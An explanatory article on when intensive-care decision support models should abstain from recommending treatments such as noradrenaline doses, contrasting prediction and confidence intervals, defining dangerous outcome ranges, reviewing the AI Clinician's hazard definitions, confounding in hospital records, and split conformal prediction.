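# When intensive care decision support should decline to recommend a treatment: abstention rules based on prediction intervals

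## What it means for a treatment model to abstain

A clinical decision support model uses a patient's measurements to recommend an action to the clinician. In intensive care, the action usually concerns a treatment that staff adjust repeatedly: the rate of an insulin infusion, the next bag of fluid, the settings of a ventilator, or the dose of a vasopressor, a drug such as noradrenaline that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. An ordinary model always makes a recommendation, whereas a model that can abstain sometimes displays that it is giving none and leaves the choice to the clinician. One way to implement abstention is to predict the range of outcomes that the proposed treatment may produce and withhold the recommendation if that range includes values that would harm the patient.

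Staff review these doses about every hour, and often more frequently, because the patient's condition changes and some of the drugs wear off fast. Noradrenaline has such a short half-life that the pump must run continuously. Greau, Lascarrou and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic versus manual changeovers of norepinephrine infusion pumps in critically ill adults*, point out that even changing an empty syringe for a full one can interrupt the flow and destabilise the patient. A model that advises on the dose may therefore make twenty recommendations a day for the same patient, so an error rate that seems small for one decision may still produce many errors over a week.

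A wrong recommendation can harm the patient if the clinician follows it. If the model recommends lowering the noradrenaline dose, the patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, may fall so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to injure the brain.

The harm from a missing recommendation is slower and easier to overlook. Merouani and colleagues (2008), in *Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control*, randomly assigned 39 patients to a controller that adjusted noradrenaline automatically from the measured MAP or to dosing at the clinician's discretion. Shock lasted a median of 28.5 hours under the controller and 57.5 under the clinicians. *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, a review of such controllers, cites a similar result from Desebbe and colleagues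 (2022). In the first two hours after heart surgery, 20 patients under automatic control spent a smaller share of the time with a MAP below 65 mmHg than 17 patients under manual control.

Neither trial involved a model that abstains. Survival at 28 days in the noradrenaline trial did not differ significantly, though 39 patients are too few to rule out a difference. But both trials suggest that patients lose some benefit when an adjustment has to wait for a busy clinician, and a model that abstains too readily reintroduces that delay.

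### The rule and a worked example

Under the overlap rule, the model recommends a treatment only if the prediction interval and the dangerous range have no value in common. Otherwise it abstains. The prediction interval is a range meant to contain this one patient's future outcome with a stated probability. The dangerous range is the set of outcome values that clinicians have judged harmful before anyone uses the model.

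In an invented example, a model is assessing whether to lower the noradrenaline dose of a patient in septic shock. For patients like this one, the predicted mean MAP over the hour after lowering the dose is 70 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg between patients. The unit has agreed that values below 60 mmHg are dangerous. If individual values follow a normal distribution, 95% of such patients will have a MAP within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, which is 70 ± 11.8, or about 58 to 82 mmHg. The model abstains because this interval includes values below 60.

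The limit of 60 mmHg is 10 mmHg, or 1.67 standard deviations, below the mean, and about 4.8% of a normal distribution lies below it. If clinicians lowered the dose for 1,000 such patients, about 48 would have a pressure below 60 mmHg.

### Why a confidence interval is the wrong range

Suppose the model's developers also supply a 95% confidence interval for the mean, and that it runs from 69 to 71 mmHg. The lower end of this interval is 9 mmHg above the dangerous range. A rule that used it would recommend lowering the dose for every patient of this kind, and the same 48 in 1,000 would end up below 60.

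The confidence interval correctly describes how precisely the data estimate an average. With a standard deviation of 6, about 140 earlier patients would give an interval of that width. A hundred times as many patients would shrink it to roughly 69.9 to 70.1, but 4.8% of patients would still have a pressure below 60. The clinician is treating one patient, whose pressure could fall anywhere in the wider range. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (Feng, Sondhi and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same observation that models usually estimate the expected outcome, while a patient wants to know the likely outcomes for herself.

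The formula for linear regression shows where the difference comes from. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give the 95% prediction interval as the predicted value plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d)

where t is a critical value close to 2 for large samples, s is the standard deviation of the model's errors, n is the number of training cases, and d grows with the square of the patient's distance from the average training case. Take away the 1 under the root and what remains is the confidence interval for the mean. Both 1/n and d shrink as data accumulate. The 1 stands for the patient's own scatter, and no amount of data on the same measurements removes it.

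People often confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals. In an experiment described in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and offered to pay more for it, compared with participants who saw 95% prediction intervals. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three further randomised experiments and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes.

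The term "prediction interval" means different things in regression and meta-analysis. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes the prediction interval in regression as a confidence interval for an individual value. In a meta-analysis, it is a range for the result a new trial might find, not for what will happen to a patient. For example, *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* gives a risk ratio of 0.73 for major adverse events, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 3.44 and a prediction interval of 0.00 to 1606.87.

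The main illustration in Kompa and colleagues' article shows the spread of a model's risk estimates. They refitted a heart disease model on 1,000 resampled datasets and plotted the risks it assigned to two patients. The average risks were 55% and 65%, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 15.3 percentage points across the refitted models. Kompa and colleagues would flag the second patient as needing more information, which is sensible, but this measure of the model's instability doesn't include how much patients vary.

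Anyone judging an abstention rule can ask its developers whether the interval would shrink to a point with unlimited data of the same kind. If it would, it is a confidence interval, even if the documentation calls it something else.

### Declining to recommend is not recommending no treatment

When the model abstains in the example, the noradrenaline keeps running at its present rate until someone changes it. Keeping that rate is also a treatment with its own range of outcomes, so the model can recommend it only after the same check. Suppose the predicted MAP at the present rate is 76 (also an invented figure), with the same standard deviation of 6. The prediction interval is then 64 to 88, which is entirely above the limit, so the model may recommend leaving the dose alone. If the model has assessed only the lower dose, it has no basis for recommending for or against the present one, and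 a display reading "do not change the dose" would misreport an abstention as advice.

Abstaining also does not imply that the clinician will do better. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) distinguish abstaining from learning to defer, in which developers estimate the human expert's errors as well as the model's and send each case to whichever is more likely to be right. The overlap rule does not estimate the clinician's errors. It hands over the decision because the treatment looks risky, and the clinician may face the same uncertainty, though often with information the model lacks, such as the patient's appearance.

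### Where the idea comes from

Engineers first called abstention the reject option, and it began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated worn print and electrical noise as a problem in decision theory. The designer assigns weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and the best machine minimises the expected loss. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. For two classes, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, give the rule of rejecting when the probability of the more likely class is below a threshold that depends on the relative losses from error and rejection. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of 0.2, an answer with probability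 w of being right has an expected loss of 1 − w, so answering is better only when w is above 0.8.

By Chow's reasoning, choosing a 95% interval in the MAP example implies a judgement about how bad an abstention is compared with a dangerous fall in pressure. With a normal distribution, the lower end of the interval is below 60 exactly when more than 2.5% of patients would fall below 60. If a recommendation that turns out well counts as no harm, the rule therefore treats one abstention as a fortieth as bad as one dangerous fall in pressure. A unit that chooses 95% applies this ratio even if it disagrees with it.

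The field's current vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener's *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010), which describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that predicts and one that accepts or rejects each case. They measure the share of cases accepted (here the recommendation rate) and the average loss on those cases. The average loss means little without the share accepted, since a model that rejects every case never errs. They also prove that for linear classifiers, under some distributions of cases, any learner that guarantees zero error must reject every case. They assume that a perfect classifier exists, but in intensive care two patients with identical charts can respond differently to the same dose.

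Developers of medical models were slow to adopt abstention. Kompa and colleagues noted that four of the most widely cited medical models published since 2016 had no way to abstain. They argue that a model should be able to return "I don't know" so that someone asks a colleague or orders another test, as a doctor does with a puzzling case. They expect this to make deployment safer and to earn clinicians' trust. That seems plausible to the extent that the model abstains on the right patients, but their article is an argument and a survey of methods, and it reports no trial in which abstaining improved care.

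### Different reasons to abstain

Uncertainty is only one reason for a treatment model to abstain. Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of rejection. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call them ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the relation between inputs and outcome, for instance because the outcome is highly variable, and novelty rejection, where the case is too unlike the training data. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the same division. Neither kind of rejection covers a patient for whom the model confidently predicts a bad outcome.

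The invented patients below show why this matters. Each row is an assessment of a lower dose of noradrenaline. The last column shows the result of abstaining when the estimated variance is too high, a kind of rule that Ruggieri and Pugnana describe for numerical predictions. The cut-off here is a standard deviation of 8.

| Patient | Predicted mean MAP | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval | Overlap rule (danger below 60) | Variance rule |
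|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 70 | 6 | 58 to 82 | Abstain | Accept |
| High but erratic pressure | 90 | 10 | 70 to 110 | Recommend | Abstain |
| Low and steady pressure | 55 | 2 | 51 to 59 | Abstain | Accept |

The variance rule accepts the patient who is heading for 55 and rejects the one who is heading for 90. It does what it was designed to do, which is avoid inaccurate predictions, but as a safety rule for treatment it gets all three patients wrong. For safety, uncertainty about the outcome matters only when the plausible outcomes include dangerous values.

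In the running example, the model abstains because the outcome varies among patients of the same kind. As the formula showed, data from more such patients would not narrow the interval. A new measurement might, because high variability can mean that the inputs lack a relevant feature, as Hendrickx and colleagues note.

Of the reasons to abstain, the overlap rule handles lack of knowledge worst. Suppose a patient has a mechanical heart pump and the training data contained no such patients. The model might still output a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 4, and the resulting interval of 67 to 83 would clear the limit. In linear regression, the distance term d would widen the interval for this patient, but many flexible models have no equivalent term. They need a separate check, such as the filter Hendrickx and colleagues describe, which compares each new case with the training data before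 the predictor runs. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a healthcare application in which such a filter blocked predictions for patients younger than those in the training data.

It is uncertain how well a model can learn to make this check itself. Feng and colleagues trained a model to predict death in hospital from the records of intensive care patients aged 40 or under. They removed age from the inputs and penalised the model for accepting cases from sparse regions of the data. When they tested it on older patients, it accepted 96.6% of them, compared with 96.7% of the younger patients, but its prediction loss rose from 0.113 to 0.467. A comparison model with a separate outlier detector accepted only 74.1% of the older patients, yet had a higher loss on them, 0.809. Feng and colleagues conclude that their model had learned which unfamiliar patients are easy to predict. That may be partly right,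 but the abstention rate barely changed while the loss quadrupled, so monitoring that rate would not have revealed that the patients had changed.

For the patient heading for a steady 55, by contrast, the model has a precise prediction that a lower dose will do harm. If the clinician saw only "no recommendation", they would have to guess whether the model had predicted harm or its prediction was too uncertain, and these call for different actions. The overlap rule does not require such a message. Kompa and colleagues point out that a model can abstain and still display its output, and in this case the output is a warning against the lower dose.

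## Deciding which outcomes count as dangerous

In the running example, the unit had already agreed that a MAP below 60 mmHg is dangerous. Clinicians usually start from a vaguer fear, such as that the kidneys will fail if staff cut the noradrenaline too soon. To turn that fear into a rule that a computer can test, the team first has to name the harm (kidney injury from too little blood flow) and choose a measurement that stands in for it (MAP). It then has to choose a time period (the next hour), set a limit (60 mmHg), and list the patients for whom that limit is wrong.

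### Choosing the outcome and the time horizon

"MAP below 60" could mean one low reading, a low hourly average or a spell of several hours. Vincent, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Mean arterial pressure and mortality in patients with distributive shock*, examined the records of 5,347 patients on vasopressors in a Boston hospital. At least one reading was below 60 in 83.7% of patients, but only 36.0% stayed below it for two hours or more, and 15.2% for four hours or more. A team that labels patients as harmed after a single low reading will label more than five times as many as a team that requires a four-hour spell.

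Patients with longer spells of low blood pressure died more often. Mortality in intensive care was 12.6% among patients whose pressure never fell below 60 mmHg, 26.1% among those whose longest spell was under two hours, and 54.5% among those with a spell of six to eight hours. Low pressure is harder to correct in sicker patients, so it may not have caused all the extra deaths. After adjusting for recorded severity, Vincent and colleagues still found that the odds of death were 4.8 times as high with a six-to-eight-hour spell.

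A single score can combine the depth and duration of hypotension. *Association between cumulative intraoperative hypotension and postoperative ICU admission*, a study of surgical patients, uses the area between the pressure curve and 65 mmHg. This score is the same for about seven minutes at 40 mmHg as for an hour at 62 mmHg, though few clinicians would regard them as equally harmful.

The outcome must also leave time for the treatment to work. Suppose a patient's MAP is 52 now and the team has chosen the lowest MAP over the next hour as its outcome. Every option, including raising the dose, will count as dangerous because the hour starts inside the dangerous range. Using the average MAP over the last 15 minutes of the hour would avoid this. But if the horizon is much longer than an hour or two, staff will have changed the dose again and the outcome will no longer reflect the recommendation.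 Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026) note in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* that there are no formal recommendations on how quickly to reach the target pressure, so guidelines don't settle which horizon to use.

The records also limit the choice of outcome. MAP readings in the Boston data were about 48 minutes apart on average, too infrequent to check a prediction of the lowest MAP in any one minute. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) introduced a patient simulator, partly to let developers test safety between measurements.

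Many developers make the records coarser still by averaging them into blocks. Hourly pressures of 52, 70, 74 and 76 become 68, which looks safe. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found such averaging or a similar step in 43 of 50 studies. In the records of patients on insulin infusions, averaging hid many episodes of low and high glucose. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same block, averaging also reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time. Insulin may then appear to rise before the high glucose that prompted the increase, and a model trained on those blocks may learn that insulin raises glucose.

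### Setting the limit, and for whom

In its international guidelines on sepsis (severe infection with organ failure), the Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg in septic shock, kept within about 5 mmHg. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests 60 to 65 mmHg. If a unit used the 65 mmHg target as its danger limit, it would count an older patient kept at 62 mmHg as harmed, even though staff had followed the guideline. Both ranges start at 60 mmHg, which makes that a defensible limit, though no trial has shown that harm begins there.

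Harm probably doesn't begin at any one value. Vincent and colleagues found that each additional two hours below a MAP threshold was associated with mortality higher by 5.1 percentage points at a threshold of 65 mmHg, 7.9 at 60 and 14.4 at 55. After adjustment, time below 80 was not associated with mortality. Choosing a limit therefore means deciding how much risk to accept. In the running example (predicted MAP 70, standard deviation 6), about 6 patients in 1,000 would fall below 55, 48 below 60 and 202 below 65. The 95% prediction interval of 58 to 82 is entirely above 55 but extends below 60, so the model recommends the lower dose with a limit of 55 but not with a limit of 60. A team should rerun its tests with neighbouring limits and publish how many recommendations change.

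A safety limit can also be too loose to protect many patients. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a limit of 8.5 mmol/L for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In a Japanese trial of older patients in septic shock, *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025), the median lactate at enrolment was about 4 mmol/L, and roughly three quarters of the patients were below 7. The 8.5 limit would therefore have classed most of them as safe.

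Some patients need a different limit. People with a traumatic brain injury may need a higher pressure, and clinicians sometimes deliberately raise it well above normal when the brain's arteries go into spasm after a brain haemorrhage. Support for a higher limit in all patients with long-standing high blood pressure is weak because the evidence conflicts. According to *Septic shock in the era of precision medicine*, such patients needed less dialysis with a target of 80 to 85 in SEPSISPAM, an earlier French trial, but Endo and colleagues found no benefit for them on any outcome.

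For each group on the list, the team can either set a separate limit or have the model abstain. Both options require the model to identify the patient's group. If the diagnosis reaches the electronic record six hours late, the model will apply the general limit during those six hours.

### The AI Clinician's four hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined hazards for the AI Clinician, a model from Imperial College London that suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor for patients with sepsis. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns which actions tend to lead to a reward, here the patient's survival at 90 days. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the developers divided the stays of 17,083 patients into four-hour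 blocks and sorted each block into one of 750 states.

The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022) reports that Jia found during a safety review that nothing in the model ruled out plainly dangerous doses. The team's clinicians then defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Festor and colleagues searched for each hazard in 984,269 data points from the same Boston database.

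| Hazard | Patient's state | Unsafe action | How often the state arose | How often clinicians then took the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | MAP below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | 29,089 (2.9%) | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Too much vasopressor | MAP above 95 | Maximum dose, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 (12.1%) | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Untreated low blood volume | MAP 55 or below and CVP 5 mmHg or below | No fluid | 661 (0.06%) | 356 (53.8%) |
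| Too much fluid | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, and more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Maximum rate, above 240 mL/hour | 9,409 (1%) | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions in all, or 2.2% of the data points. The rows add up to 1,000 more, perhaps because one decision can count under two hazards. The original AI Clinician made 20,079 unsafe decisions. It did better than the clinicians on three hazards, and on the fourth, untreated low blood volume, the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the clinicians' unsafe decisions were cases of untreated low blood pressure, so the totals mostly reflect that one hazard.

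The team then retrained the model with a 30-point penalty, chosen by trial and error, for every decision that met one of the definitions. The retrained model made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 12% fewer than the clinicians, and suggested low doses of vasopressor more often. Its estimated value on the reward scale was 90, compared with 99.5 for the original model and 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the model became safer with little loss of performance.

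That conclusion rests on old records, and no clinician acted on either model's advice. Value estimates from four-hour blocks may also be unreliable. When Frost and colleagues trained insulin models on averaged data, the standard estimate predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the models achieved with simulated patients.

### Penalising unsafe actions compared with abstaining

The AI Clinician doesn't abstain. It was retrained with a penalty for unsafe actions, but a large enough expected reward outweighs the penalty, so the model could still recommend 18,929 actions that its team had defined as unsafe. A check at the bedside would have blocked all of them, because each definition uses only the patient's current measurements and the proposed dose.

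But if a patient has a MAP of 50 and no vasopressor running, abstention leaves the hypotension untreated until a clinician acts, while the retrained model might suggest a low dose. In that situation the penalty may do more good than abstention.

The two methods also catch different mistakes. In the running example, the patient's pressure is acceptable, and the danger is what will happen after staff lower the dose. None of the four hazards covers this, because each describes the patient's present state. The overlap rule does cover it if the model predicts well. A developer could penalise hazards in training, block any that remain, and then apply the overlap rule to the recommendations that pass. Festor and colleagues similarly propose combining their safety constraints with the model's estimate of its uncertainty.

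### Poor proxies and missing context

The two fluid hazards use CVP to judge how full the circulation is, but it is a poor indicator. *Changes in central venous pressure during a fluid challenge* explains that CVP also depends on the heart's stiffness and right-sided function, the pressure inside the chest and vessel tone. De Backer and Vincent (2018), in *Should we measure the central venous pressure to guide fluid management?*, defend continuing to measure CVP as long as clinicians understand its limits, but acknowledge that many studies found better predictors of the response to fluid. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests watching how blood flow changes after a small test, such as raising the patient's legs.

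Festor and colleagues acknowledge that CVP was the closest approximation in their data. Using it may be reasonable in a retrospective study, but in a bedside rule, a CVP of 15 caused by high pressure in the chest could lead the rule not to recommend fluid for a patient who needs it.

The clinicians' 53.7% rate of leaving low pressure untreated is not an error rate. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to have less organ failure and lower lactate, so staff may have tolerated a low pressure because the patient was otherwise well. Some were probably dying patients whom the researchers had tried to exclude, and for whom doctors had stopped pursuing a target. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* explains that nobody can electronically record the water a patient loses through skin and breath, so a model may recommend more fluid when the clinician can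 see that the patient is waterlogged.

These gaps weaken the comparison between clinicians and the model, because a decision counted against a clinician may have been correct. They also affect any dangerous range defined by outcomes, since a MAP of 54 may be harmless in one patient and disastrous in another. Before fixing a limit, a team could have clinicians read the full notes of a sample of patients who crossed the proposed limit and judge how many came to harm.

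### Guarding both ends

Setting a limit on only one side pushes recommendations toward the opposite harm. In the running example, the only limit is a minimum MAP of 60. The lower dose fails the check because its interval (58 to 82) extends below 60, while the present dose passes (64 to 88). Suppose a higher dose would bring the predicted MAP to 86, with an interval of 74 to 98. It would pass by a wider margin, and so would any larger dose. The rule would therefore allow unlimited noradrenaline while blocking attempts to reduce it. If the team set a limit only on high pressure, the rule would allow low pressure to go untreated.

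Too much treatment can be fatal. Endo and colleagues randomly assigned 518 patients aged 65 or older to a mean arterial pressure (MAP) target of either 80 to 85 mm Hg or 65 to 70 mm Hg. By 90 days, 39.3% of the high-target group had died, compared with 28.6% of the low-target group. The trial ended early because interim results suggested harm, and trials that stop early tend to exaggerate effects. SEPSISPAM compared the same targets and found no difference in mortality, although irregular heart rhythms were more common with the higher target.

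*What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* suggests that the harm may come from excess vasopressor use rather than the pressure itself, especially use of vasopressin, which staff add to noradrenaline. The high-target group received a median of 34.0 units of vasopressin over three days, compared with 11.8 in the other group. If the drugs cause the harm, an upper limit on MAP will miss a patient who needs a very large dose just to reach 70, so the team should also limit the dose.

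Adding an upper limit means the model makes fewer recommendations. The prediction interval in the example is about 23.5 mmHg wide. With limits of 60 and 95 mmHg, the model can recommend a dose if the predicted MAP is between 71.8 and 83.2. If the upper limit is lowered to 85, the prediction must fall between 71.8 and 73.2, and even the present dose no longer qualifies. If the safe range is narrower than the prediction interval, the model abstains for every patient.

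### Why the tested outcome is not death

The overlap rule can't use death as its outcome, even though patients care about surviving. Death is a yes-or-no outcome, and a 95% prediction has to allow for it whenever the patient's risk is above 5%. Mortality in Vincent and colleagues' patients was 29.4%, and it was 10.2% even among those whose pressure never fell below 65. The model would abstain for nearly all of these patients, whatever the dose.

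Developers could instead predict how much a dose changes the risk of death, but the effect of one hour's dose is too small to estimate. Endo and colleagues kept their groups on different targets for up to three days, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in mortality was still 2.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

MAP responds within the hour and staff already measure it, so a unit can reasonably use it to check each recommendation. But the same trial shows the risk of relying on it, because mortality was higher in the group with the higher pressure. Morgenstern (2025), in *The continuing quest to treat numbers, not patients (OPTRESS)*, asks whether this is another case of medicine doing harm in pursuit of better numbers on a monitor. The unit should therefore judge the system as a whole by deaths and organ failure.

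### Whether written rules would be enough

For some hazards, a team can write down which actions are unsafe and doesn't need a model. For example, a fixed check can rule out the maximum vasopressor dose in a patient whose MAP is above 95. This takes fewer resources than machine learning and is easier to verify.

Such rules leave most of the decision open. The states in the four hazards account for at most 16% of the data points that Festor and colleagues searched. In those states, the rules exclude only some of the AI Clinician's 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose and do not identify the best of the rest. The AI Clinician's developers say in the University of York article that they may not know the ideal dose for a patient, but they know that more fluid harms someone who already has too much.

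A clinician who knows that a MAP below 60 is harmful must also predict which dose will take this patient below 60. An experienced nurse or a simple dosing protocol might predict this as well as a model. Festor and colleagues compared their models only with clinicians' past decisions, and a comparison with a written protocol would test the objection more directly.

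## Predicting a range of outcomes for a proposed treatment

To apply the overlap rule, a team needs a prediction interval for the MAP that would follow the proposed dose. Hospital records show only the MAP that followed the doses clinicians chose, and clinicians chose those doses based on the patient's condition. An interval can therefore describe those records accurately and still be badly wrong about a dose the model proposes.

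Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. For one patient at one moment, Y(a) is the MAP that would follow dose a, whether or not anyone gives it. If a nurse runs the noradrenaline at 0.2 µg/kg/min, Y(0.2) is recorded and Y(0.1) can never be observed. For repeated decisions, *Causal Longitudinal Prior-Fitted Networks for Counterfactual Outcome Prediction* (2026) defines the target as the outcome under a planned sequence of treatments, given the patient's history. That history includes only the measurements and treatments up to the moment of decision.

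### How sicker patients distort the records

In another invented example, a hospital has records of 1,000 patients in septic shock, half mild and half severe. In both groups, the high dose of noradrenaline produces a mean arterial pressure 12 mmHg higher than the low dose does. Individual pressures vary around each mean with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg. Clinicians nearly always give the high dose to severe cases and the low dose to mild ones.

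| Severity | Dose | Patients | Mean MAP an hour later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Low | 490 | 76 |
| Mild | High | 10 | 88 |
| Severe | Low | 10 | 58 |
| Severe | High | 490 | 70 |

Suppose the developers leave severity out of the model. The average MAP is 75.6 after the low dose and 70.4 after the high dose, so the drug appears to lower blood pressure by about 5 mmHg. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both the dose and the outcome.

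The prediction interval is also wrong. Of the patients who received the low dose, 95% had a MAP between 62 and 88. The whole interval is above 60, so the model would recommend the low dose for everyone. If clinicians followed that recommendation, MAP would fall below 60 in 63% of the severe cases and in about 317 of the 1,000 patients overall. Checking the interval against the old records would not reveal the problem, because it contains 95% of the outcomes that followed the low dose.

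If the developers add severity to the model, it predicts a mean of 58 for a severe case on the low dose, with an interval of 46 to 70. The model abstains, but its prediction is now based on only ten patients.

### What the developers have to assume

*Conformal Prediction for Dose-Response Models with Continuous Treatments* (Verhaeghe, Jonkers and Van Hoecke, 2024) lists three standard assumptions for estimating potential outcomes from records: unconfoundedness, positivity and consistency. All three are hard to satisfy in intensive care.

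Unconfoundedness means that, among patients with the same recorded data, the choice of dose is unrelated to the potential outcomes. But staff also act on unrecorded information, such as mottled skin or a plan to turn the patient in ten minutes. If nurses lower the dose only in patients who look well, the records will make lowering it seem safer than it is for other patients with the same chart. We cannot tell from the records alone whether this has happened.

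Positivity, also called overlap, means that every kind of patient sometimes receives each dose. Protocols and common sense make this less likely. In the Boston records that Festor and colleagues searched, clinicians rarely gave the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with a MAP above 95. Records contain less evidence about alternative doses when clinicians agree more about which dose to give.

Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome of the recorded dose. Suppose a nurse lowers the dose, sees the MAP fall to 54 after ten minutes and raises the dose again. An hourly record may show a lower dose followed by a MAP of 68. The MAP of 68 is the outcome of lowering the dose with a nurse ready to reverse the change, so a model trained on such records will predict too high a MAP when no nurse is free to do so.

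Repeated decisions add a difficulty that *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) calls treatment-confounder feedback. The noradrenaline dose at 9:00 affects the MAP at 10:00, which the nurse uses to set the next dose. If developers hold the 10:00 MAP fixed when estimating how the 9:00 dose affects the MAP at 13:00, they remove part of that effect, but if they ignore it, they leave the later doses confounded. They can instead weight each record by the inverse of the probability of the treatments the patient received, or use the g-formula to predict the patient's state step by step under the planned doses. Both methods still need records of every important confounder. A one-hour horizon avoids most of this difficulty, because the model can take the current MAP and past doses as inputs and predict only the next step.

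### Models that produce a range

A physiological model uses equations for the body's response to a drug and adds a random component for whatever the equations leave out. Suppose the proposal in the running example is to lower the dose by 0.05 µg/kg/min, and that MAP changes on average by 120 mmHg for each µg/kg/min. The expected fall is 6 mmHg, from 76 to 70. If sensitivity to the drug varies between patients with a standard deviation of 60 mmHg per µg/kg/min, this variation adds a standard deviation of 3 mmHg to the prediction. If everything else adds 5.2 mmHg, the total is √(3² + 5.2²), or 6 mmHg, and the 95% interval is again 58 to 82. With more complicated equations, developers simulate the hour thousands of times and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval's limits. Models that predict a patient's changing sensitivity to insulin work similarly.

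The equations can rule out the absurd result in the confounding example, where noradrenaline seemed to lower blood pressure, but the estimate of how much noradrenaline raises it can still be wrong.

A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, updates it with data, and averages its predictions over the values that remain plausible. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that gives a normal distribution for the outcome at every combination of inputs. Verhaeghe (2025) used a Gaussian process and an ensemble of quantile models to predict blood levels of the antibiotic piperacillin in critically ill patients in *The Design of Predictive and Uncertainty-Calibrated Treatment Models*. Bayesian intervals are correct if the model's assumptions are correct, but developers often can't verify those assumptions.

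An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that needs less computation. It repeats a prediction while randomly switching off parts of one neural network. In both cases, developers often use the spread of the predictions as the interval. As with Kompa and colleagues' refitted heart disease models, this leaves out how much an individual patient's outcome can vary around the prediction.

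Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal prediction for causal effects of continuous treatments*, tested dropout on synthetic data, where they knew the outcome of every dose. When they set the dose to a fixed value, dropout intervals with a 95% target contained between 2% and 28% of the true outcomes. Their own conformal intervals contained all of them, which suggests they were wider than necessary.

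Quantile regression predicts the ends of the interval directly. For a 95% interval, developers train one model to predict the value that 2.5% of similar patients fall below, and another to predict the value that 97.5% fall below. Both models are trained with the pinball loss, which weights overestimates and underestimates differently. For the lower end, the loss is 0.975 for each mmHg by which the outcome falls below the prediction, and 0.025 for each mmHg by which it exceeds the prediction. If the predicted lower end is 58 mmHg, an outcome of 70 gives a loss of 12 × 0.025 = 0.3, and an outcome of 55 gives a loss of 3 × 0.975 = 2.9. The average loss is lowest when 2.5% of outcomes fall below the prediction.

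Quantile regression can give a wider interval to an erratic patient than to a steady one, and the interval needn't be symmetrical. But the fitted quantiles are only estimates. In a house-price example from Sousa's *Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2022), intervals intended to have 90% coverage had 69.3% before a conformal correction and 92.1% after it.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out patients to set the width of its intervals. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give a general procedure. For blood pressure it works as follows:

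1. Divide the patients into a training set and a calibration set, and fit the model on the training set alone.
2. Choose a score that is larger when the prediction is worse. The simplest is the absolute error, s = |y − f(x)|, where x is the patient's data including the dose, f(x) is the predicted MAP and y is the MAP that followed.
3. Compute the score for each of the n calibration cases and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
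4. Let q be the kth smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
5. For a new patient, the interval contains every value of y whose score is at most q, which here means f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 199 calibration cases and an error level of 0.05, the interval extends above and below the prediction by the 190th smallest calibration error, since 200 × 0.95 = 190. If that error is 12 mmHg, a patient with a predicted mean arterial pressure of 70 mmHg gets an interval of 58 to 82 mmHg.

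If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so it will be among the lowest 190 with probability 190/200, or 95%. This holds for any distribution of blood pressure, even if the model is inaccurate. A poor model has large errors, so its intervals are wide and the overlap rule abstains more often.

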